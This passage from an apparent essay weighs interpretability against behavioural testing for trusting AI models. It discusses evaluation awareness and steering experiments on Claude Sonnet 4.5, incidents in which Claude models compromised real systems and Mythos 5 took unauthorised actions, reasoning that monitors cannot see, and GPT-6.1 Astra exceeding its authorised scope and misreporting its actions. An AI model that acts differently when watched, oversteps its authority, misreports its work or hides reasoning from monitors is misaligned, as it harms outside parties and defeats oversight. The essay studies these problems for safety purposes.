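| Bad examples used | Toxic persona feature clearly more active | Misalignment score above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | with 5% bad examples | with 75% |
| Subtly wrong health advice | with 5% bad examples | with 25% |

With 5% bad examples, the models scored 0% for misalignment. A developer relying on that score would have had no reason to worry, but watching the feature would have given them a reason to check the training data. Judging by the 44 questions, the raised feature was a false alarm about the models, but it was a sign of a real problem in the data.

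A different behavioural test might also have given a warning. Wang and colleagues trained another model to cheat on coding problems, and it too scored 0% on the 44 questions, although the toxic persona feature had become more active. Other behavioural tests showed that the model had become more deceptive. In that case the feature was useful mainly as a sign that the 44 questions were the wrong ones to use.

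The study had several advantages that an ordinary audit would lack. Other researchers had already discovered emergent misalignment by looking at outputs. Wang and colleagues used the same 44 questions to find features that had changed and to test what those features did. When they searched using only the training examples, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that increased most, but someone who didn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would have had to pick it out of that list. The extra training was also short and narrow, so the harmful change was probably one of the largest inside the model.

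Even so, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI became more optimistic about SAEs, and said they had made faster progress with them than with simpler ways of reading activations. Three months earlier, Google DeepMind had reported that SAEs did worse than an ordinary probe at detecting harmful requests. The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. Google DeepMind knew what it wanted to detect and had thousands of labelled examples, which suits a probe. OpenAI wanted to know what had changed, and an SAE could supply a list of candidates.

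The repair did not depend on the internal evidence. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment a model had learned from insecure code, and training on correct health advice worked almost as well.

### Test recognition

A behavioural test is meant to show what a model will do in ordinary use, but a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Test recognition, often called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated. Its effect on a score is easy to calculate:

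measured rate of misbehaviour = r × (rate in tests the model recognises) + (1 − r) × (rate in other tests)

where r is the share of tests that the model recognises. Suppose that a model recognises 80% of the tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. The measured rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10% = 2%. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, the model would misbehave in 10% of comparable situations. More tests of the same kind would make the 2% more precise without bringing it any closer to 10%.

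Testers can throw away results in which a model mentions that it has recognised a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for such remarks and found very few. It treats the count as a lower bound on how often models recognised a test, because some may not have mentioned it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, uses two measures of whether models recognize that they are being tested. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), it counts how often a model mentions a test unprompted, and it also asks models to distinguish tests from real use. The first measure can miss a model that recognizes a test without saying so. The second shows whether a model can tell tests from real use when asked, though it may not do so during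 an ordinary test.

More realistic tests would help, but the same study argues that models may inevitably recognize some tests. Testers want to know what a model would do in high-stakes situations where nobody uses it yet. A model that has information about how people use it could reasonably suspect a test because the stakes are so high.

The problem affected the evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, measured low rates of deception but could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised it was being tested. That caveat applied to some of the evidence for Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 4.5 was its most aligned model yet.

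### Steering a model away from recognition

Anthropic tried to measure the effect of recognition by intervening on Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report released with the model, describes an audit that the company believed was the first of its kind on a leading model.

The researchers first used an SAE to compare the finished model with a copy from earlier in training. Features for fake, fictional and machine-generated text were among those that had become most active on tests of misbehaviour. In one set of tests, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about a test.

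They then chose 14 directions that might represent recognition. Ten were SAE features. The researchers got the other four from pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for the other. They suppressed one direction at a time while the model worked through scenarios with an incentive to do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files before an inspection.

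| Test | Mentions of a test, normal model | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

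On the invented scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. For most directions, suppression led to misaligned actions in at most 5% of scenarios, and the highest rate was 8% to 9%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength, and the model took no misaligned actions. This makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have produced the same result.

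The smaller effects are weak evidence. One misaligned action in 100 scenarios is hard to tell from none, since a model with a true rate of 1% would take no misaligned actions in more than a third of such tests. The highest of 14 rates also tends to overstate the effect of that direction, just as the best of many private entries overstated a model's quality on Chatbot Arena. But a rise from 0 to 8 or 9 is too large to dismiss as chance.

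Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. Even the worst version of the model with recognition suppressed behaved no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. That comparison may understate the improvement, because suppressing recognition in Sonnet 4, which nobody did, might have made it misbehave more often. Suppression had a larger effect on an earlier copy of Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases then misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4.

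The main doubt is whether the researchers changed only the model's recognition that it was being tested. A direction might combine "this is a test" with "behave ethically", and suppressing it could then make the model behave worse for reasons other than failing to recognize the test. Anthropic thought this unlikely because neither the sentence pairs nor the features seemed to concern good or bad conduct, but could not rule it out. The steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for an unsteered model that misbehaves. The researchers also adjusted the strength of the steering by trial and error.

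The researchers also checked whether the features matter when nobody steers the model. They took 1,000 responses from the earlier copy and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the features' activity predicted which responses were misaligned better than chance, but only weakly. Recognition therefore probably affects ordinary behaviour, but these features explain little of the variation between responses.

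Another problem is that a model may be able to detect the steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a direction to their activations. The best one detected 95.5% of the additions, named the right concept 71.2% of the time, and gave no false alarms. The models needed special training for this, so the result does not show that Sonnet 4.5 detected the steering. But testers can't assume steering is invisible, and a model that detected it would have one more clue that it was in a test.

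Despite these doubts, the audit estimated how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved if it had taken the test scenarios to be real, which behavioural tests could not easily do. Those tests had shown that the model often mentioned being tested and never misbehaved in 100 scenarios. Anthropic recommended white-box audits before every major release, as well as more realistic behavioural tests. It found no evidence that the model was trying to fool anyone, and suggested that recognising a test might simply make the model's ethical principles more prominent.

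### Later evidence on recognition

Research on other models has given mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which steering changed safety-related behaviour by amounts and in directions that varied by model. In another study, adding or removing written remarks about a test had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Models that mention a test often behave more safely, but neither the remark nor recognising the test necessarily causes the safer behaviour.

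When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, it used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so, and that other methods supported the findings. According to RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time*, descriptions indicating that the model thought it was being tested appeared for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

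Such descriptions can be wrong, so the 26% is only a rough measure of how often the model recognised the benchmark. The contrast with real conversations is more informative because the same tool produced both figures. But the difference may partly reflect subject matter, since SWE-bench consists entirely of programming tasks, unlike ordinary conversations. A comparison with real programming sessions would be fairer.

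It is also unclear how much recognition matters on a test like this. Recognition is a greater threat to tests of what a model chooses to do than to tests of what it can do. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested can get a better result by being honest, but a model that suspects a programming test still has to write code that works.

Anthropic did not think that Opus 4.6's recognition of tests was hiding important problems. In a passage quoted by Upstox, its report bases this view on better tests, interpretability tools, and observations of the model in pilot use. By June 2026, test recognition had become more common. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had been modest so far, but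 Anthropic considered the trend worth watching.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a related measure of how often the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. A revision to the card clarifies that OpenAI counts only reasoning that the model writes down. The measure could therefore fall because the model thinks less about its graders or because it writes less of that thinking down, and readers could not tell which from the number alone.

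### Investigations of real incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompt told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's first explanation was that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

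The remedy depends on whether that explanation is right. If the models had no signs that the systems were real, the main remedy is to configure the tests properly. If they had such signs and carried on anyway, the models themselves need to change.

Anthropic first based its account on the models' written reasoning. By the end of August it had identified two faults in the models as well as the security failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these faults as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September Anthropic corrected its original diagnosis. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

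To reach the new diagnosis, investigators generated alternative continuations of the transcripts, tested the models outside the original context, and analysed their activations. Only the activation analysis is white-box. It provided evidence about the models' beliefs that did not depend on the models' own account, and July's explanation had lacked such evidence. But the correction drew on all three methods, so it does not show that analysing activations would have been enough by itself.

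Searches of transcripts revealed the incidents themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found three of them among about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. That is about one in 47,000, so a test of a few hundred runs would probably have found none. The search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from which an automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

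Nobody could have analysed activations in detail on 481 million transcripts, so investigators used behavioural evidence to decide where to look. They then used internal evidence to help work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic also planned a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

AISI reported a separate incident in August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions that affected people outside the test, including a software developer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and AISI found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test.

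Both explanations predict the same good behaviour in the test, so rerunning it would not show which is correct. Researchers could suppress the newer models' recognition that they are being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, or observe the models in situations they can't distinguish from real use. If the improvement remained, better training would be the more likely explanation.

Most problems that developers report are less dramatic and can be found by ordinary observation. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or bypassed a restriction to reach data. The company said the effects were minimal. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to complete some tasks by unintended means. The models often wrote nothing about this in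 their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked, so the evidence came from their actions.

### Reasoning that models do not write out

A model's written reasoning has been one of the most useful sources of evidence about it, as in Google DeepMind's investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Written reasoning is an output, so it counts as behavioural evidence, but it can show intermediate steps that the final answer leaves out, though only if the model writes down the steps that matter.

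AISI tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without written working. It estimated how long a strong competition student would need for the hardest problems that each model could solve. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that this time rose from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model to about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra.

The minutes are a rough measure of how difficult the problems are, not of how long the model spent on them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a different set of tasks to estimate the length of task at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The paper puts this between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It also cites an AISI figure of 30 minutes for mathematics. Astra's limit was hard to locate because it could do so many of the tasks.

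Whatever the exact figure, the change came faster than researchers had expected. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. AISI had also expected oversight to become harder. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how audits, monitoring and incident investigations were likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

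Monitors may miss more when a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, even though the model is not necessarily hiding anything. Llama3-8B, for example, also subtracts without written steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Such a monitor can't check reasoning steps that aren't written down. As models manage longer tasks without writing out their reasoning, more of the decisions that a developer would want to check may go unrecorded.

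This strengthens the case for examining activations, although the tools are not ready. Circuit tracing can follow a short chain of reasoning, such as Dallas to Texas to Austin. Activation oracles have recovered single words and brief instructions, though often with many wrong answers. But a problem that takes a good student 40 minutes may involve dozens of steps, some of which lead nowhere.

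## Must a system be understood before it is trusted?

Developers release models that nobody can fully explain, and people rely on them for work in which mistakes do harm. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much evidence trust requires. Some researchers think a good enough record of behaviour can justify trust in a model, as it does for people. Others think evaluators also need to understand the model's mechanism, because its record can't show how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. Neel Nanda doubts that either approach will make the most advanced systems highly reliable.

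### People, lithium and anaesthetics

The position paper *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* (2026) argues that demanding a mechanistic account of AI is a double standard. Hospitals choose surgeons by their training and results, not by scanning their brains. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder and give patients anaesthetics without a complete account of how either works. Scientists have not fully explained the mechanism of anything as complex as a brain, so the paper argues that there is no reason to require such an explanation for a language model.

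The paper also argues that brains and language models are similar enough to share a standard of evaluation. For example, when its researchers limited how much models from four families could write while reasoning, the models got worse at problems that require combining several steps, but not at ones they could solve by matching patterns. The researchers compare this to the effect of mental overload on people. But people and models could struggle with the same problems and still differ in whether they keep behaving well after a test.

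Instead of asking whether someone understands a model, the paper would ask how well they can predict it. It proposes a benchmark on which behavioural and internal methods compete to make predictions under four increasingly difficult sets of conditions. The most demanding check is whether a method also works on a different model. A pilot study reports Brier scores, which for yes-or-no questions are usually

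Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a lower score is better. The pilot used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. On unfamiliar kinds of data, a linear probe on the model's activations scored 0.501, while predictions based on behaviour scored 0.104.

The paper describes a score of 0.501 as chance. By the formula above, it would be worse than chance, since always answering 50% would score 0.25. Some versions of the score add the errors for both possible answers, which makes chance 0.5. The probe failed either way, but the test covered only one small model and two sets of questions. A probe also isn't a mechanistic explanation. Another probe, which Smith and colleagues trained to detect harmful requests, was almost perfect on unfamiliar examples.

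### Where the comparison fails

Lithium shows that people can reasonably rely on something without knowing exactly how it works. But the evidence for an approved drug is usually better than the evidence about a model. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to groups at random, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. The compound stays the same for decades, and future patients have much the same bodies as those in the trial. Doctors also regularly test the blood of people who take lithium, because a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one.

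AI models change much faster than drugs. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and a good record for the first is only indirect evidence about the second. Users also make requests and connect tools that testers never tried. Researchers can't reliably prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested, though they can hide from patients in a drug trial whether their pills contain the drug.

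People, like models, may behave well only while someone is watching. Employers therefore supervise new staff, check work afterwards and limit the damage that any one person can do. Developers can do much of this with models by monitoring them and restricting their permissions. However, a company that uses a thousand copies of a model relies on a single set of weights, which is very different from relying on a thousand people.

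Suppose 1,000 building guards each have a 1% chance of accepting a bribe. If they decide independently, about ten will accept. Now suppose the guards are copies of one model, which has a 1% chance of having a flaw that makes it accept. The average number of failures is still ten, but either none of the guards accepts or all of them do. The owner of the buildings could probably cope with ten bad guards, but not with a thousand.

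The double-standard argument is therefore a good reason to reject a rule that nobody may use a system before explaining it. But it doesn't show that the behavioural evidence for current models is good enough, because the track records of surgeons and drugs come with safeguards that models partly lack.

### Situations nobody has tested

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers also need to know how a system's parts work together, because they can't test it on every input it might meet. Their main example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label that read "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook think ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this mistake. But researchers found neurons inside CLIP that respond to both images and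 text, which explains the mistake and predicts similar ones. A similar weakness could be dangerous in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

Testers could have discovered the problem by sticking labels on objects, but someone would have had to think of trying this. Testers who know about the neurons have a reason to try images with writing in them. The final proof must still come from behavioural tests, since the neurons matter to airport security only if labels make the scanner misidentify objects.

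The mechanism sometimes matters even when a model's behaviour looks right. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda discussed an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to work well, and the model even gave train directions to Rome. But after an edit like this, if someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the model may again answer Rome. According to Nanda, the edit can drown out the old fact without removing it.

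Nanda thinks that attempts to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have the same weakness. They mostly suppress the knowledge, and someone with full control of a model can undo the suppression quite easily. A model that gives no useful answers about biological weapons may therefore be reasonably safe to offer through a website but not to publish as an open-weight model. Its score on a test of such questions would be the same in both cases. Testers could still check whether the knowledge is only suppressed by trying to bring it back, even without a full account of the mechanism.

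Cases like these are a good reason to look for particular mechanisms that would make a model unsafe. Kästner and Crook go further and hope to explain how a system works as a whole. Nobody has done this for a modern language model, and nobody will if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about how complex these models are. In that case, requiring such an explanation would exclude every capable model, however well it behaved.

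### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

The best-known argument that developers need to understand their models soon is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei compares testing for deception by talking to a model with finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may tell you something, but you wouldn't want to depend on them. He wants something closer to a medical scan that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat any problems with more training, and scan it again.

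Amodei wrote in the essay that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei saw the work as urgent because he expected that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work.

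By December 2026, the 2027 goal looked very unlikely to be met. In audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, white-box tools helped with some planted flaws, but investigators missed most of the best-hidden ones whatever tools they had. Anthropic's interpretability team has also prioritized more immediate safety work over explaining whole networks. Lindsey writes that this work includes explaining to the public why models misbehaved.

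Anthropic's more recent public commitments are also narrower. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* promised that the company's assessments of its models' alignment would include interpretability evidence by October 1. In October, Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards included this evidence. It had also tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than planned. It then retired the goal in its current form while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. Including interpretability evidence in every assessment is progress, but a developer can do that long before the evidence is reliable enough to find most problems.

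Amodei's view of the timetable has changed as well. In 2025 he wrote that people could steer the technology's progress but not stop it. In September 2026 he published another essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls it a real reversal. One of Amodei's reasons for changing his view was that AI systems were getting better at building their successors. If interpretability can't catch up in time, the other way to close the gap is to slow the models' development.

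### Several imperfect checks

Nanda once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and possibly the only one. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why he changed his mind. The argument for his earlier view was that a clever deceptive model could say whatever people wanted to hear, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. Nanda thinks this argument applies a double standard, because it relies on the flaws in behavioural tests while assuming that interpretability has no equally serious flaws.

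One such flaw is that researchers can find evidence of deception inside a model, but it is very hard to prove that there is none. Even if they understood 99% of the model, the deception could be in the rest. One reader of Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. Another objection was that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that its feature labels don't describe, so the part that researchers believe they understand might still contain something harmful.

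Nanda recommends combining many checks, none of which has to be very reliable. The chance that all of them miss a dangerous model is

chance that every check misses = (chance the first misses) × (chance the second misses if the first has) × …

Suppose each check misses 20% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, two checks together miss 4%, and five miss about 0.03%. Nanda suggests, very roughly, that a highly reliable safeguard would have a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Five independent checks would meet that standard. But if the second check misses exactly the models that the first one missed, adding it catches no more dangerous models. The main danger is a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since it might deceive several checks at once.

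Nanda's main reason for keeping interpretability is that internal methods may fail for different reasons from behavioural tests, so they can add protection even if they are no more accurate. He also describes ways to make behavioural tests harder to fool. If copies of a model can't coordinate their answers, testers could ask many of them the same questions and look for inconsistencies. Testers could also edit a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that it isn't in a test.

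The argument doesn't establish that high reliability is impossible. Nanda admits that forecasting research is highly questionable, and that he can't predict what large numbers of advanced AI systems might discover if they worked on interpretability. He also corrected his essay after deciding that it had overstated the claim made by Amodei, who had not called interpretability the only reliable path. Both think interpretability is worth funding, but they disagree about how much to rely on it.

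### Behaviour in many contexts

The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers can't interpret what they find inside a model until they have studied its behaviour in many different contexts. The paper is mainly about claims that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions.

A probe may find a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, but that direction could reflect what the model accepts rather than what it believes. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept a client's innocence during a trial without believing it. Belief and acceptance both guide what someone does, and both can involve treating a statement as true. But a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. A researcher therefore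 has to vary the evidence and the stakes to tell them apart, and Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too crude for this.

When Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic at first concluded that the models had believed they were in a simulation. The models might instead have adopted that as a working assumption because it helped them finish the task. If so, stronger evidence that the systems were real might not have stopped them.

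Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields to find things in the dark, and change their signals when another fish's field interferes. Researchers mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that whole-body signals came mainly from other fish, while signals from prey reached only a small part of the body. When they applied signals to small areas, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

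For language models, Friedman and Duede would vary four things: the training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools available to the model, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They want the tests to be severe, meaning that a claim would probably fail them if it were false. Such testing is much more demanding than an ordinary benchmark. Even ten versions of each of the four would give 10,000 combinations, and a tester would have to run each one many times to detect rare failures.

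Testing a model in more contexts would help to distinguish real dispositions from accidents of a particular prompt, but the model might still recognise all 10,000 combinations as tests. Friedman and Duede raise the possibility of models that change their behaviour when they detect an observer, but leave open how to design tests for them. They reject the idea that mechanistic research could provide most of the answer, but not the research itself.

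*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which behavioural tests identify a pattern and mechanistic research then explains how the model produces it. The paper accepts that mechanistic analysis can support strong causal claims about a system, but doubts whether researchers can turn those claims into descriptions of behaviour that hold in other settings.

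### A release stopped by tests

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in internal alignment tests. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that one tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

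OpenAI did not need to know the mechanism to make this decision. If a model exceeds its authority in a test and then gives a false account of its actions, the developer has a reason to keep it from the public. The comparison with the previous model strengthens the evidence. Any single rate might be too low because the models recognised the tests, but it is still a warning if the new model does clearly worse than the previous model on the same tests.

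The evidence would have been much harder to interpret if GPT-6.1 Astra had passed, because a model that behaves well in a thousand tests may still behave badly in a situation they didn't cover. A single bad action is enough to prove that a model can act badly, so behavioural evidence gives better grounds for stopping a release than for approving one. Internal evidence has a similar limit, because failing to find a mechanism for deception would be only mildly reassuring, even though finding one would be alarming.

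Knowing why the model misbehaved would still help OpenAI fix it, and would also affect how people should describe the problem. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) asks researchers to label each claim as behavioural, functional or causal-mechanistic, and to avoid words that imply intent unless they have causal-mechanistic evidence, which requires an intervention with a predictable effect. By this standard, a tester who had seen only the model's false reports could call them false, but could not say that the model intended to deceive anyone.

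### The case for releasing a model

A developer who wants to release a model, or use it internally, has to argue that nothing serious is wrong with it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such an argument. One of its central claims is that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive form of misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this in four ways:

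- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The specific processes used to train these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The company's alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

Interpretability contributes mainly through the alignment assessment, which also includes behavioural tests. No single argument is strong enough to justify "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them, as Nanda recommends, and on their not all being wrong for the same reason. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the alignment assessment, and probably the lessons from earlier models too, since much of what Anthropic knows about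 them also came from tests.

The company doesn't rely only on the models being well aligned. Other parts of the report argue that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that monitoring and restrictions would probably prevent a catastrophe if they misbehaved.

### What the law asks for

Current laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose what they do, but don't require a mechanistic explanation of how their models work. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes into more detail about evaluations. It asks for state-of-the-art methods suited to the model and the risk, such as benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations, but it doesn't require a mechanistic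 explanation either.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring understanding. Kästner and Crook quote a 2021 draft under which the people who oversee a high-risk system should "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. They argue that overseers would therefore need detailed knowledge of how the system works. But someone can learn a good deal about a system's limits by testing it, as pilots know the limits of an aircraft without being able to design one. The final law also replaced "fully" with the weaker "properly".

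Amodei argued in 2025 against requiring companies to scan their models' internals, because the methods were so new that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. This still seems sensible while the methods miss so many problems. A scanning requirement could lead companies to run whatever scan the law specified, whether or not it found anything.

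Amodei acknowledged disclosure's own weakness in his September 2026 essay, writing of Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball). His remedy is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic plans to publish a proposal in December on how governments could support them. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) raises the same concern about OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. He approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public.
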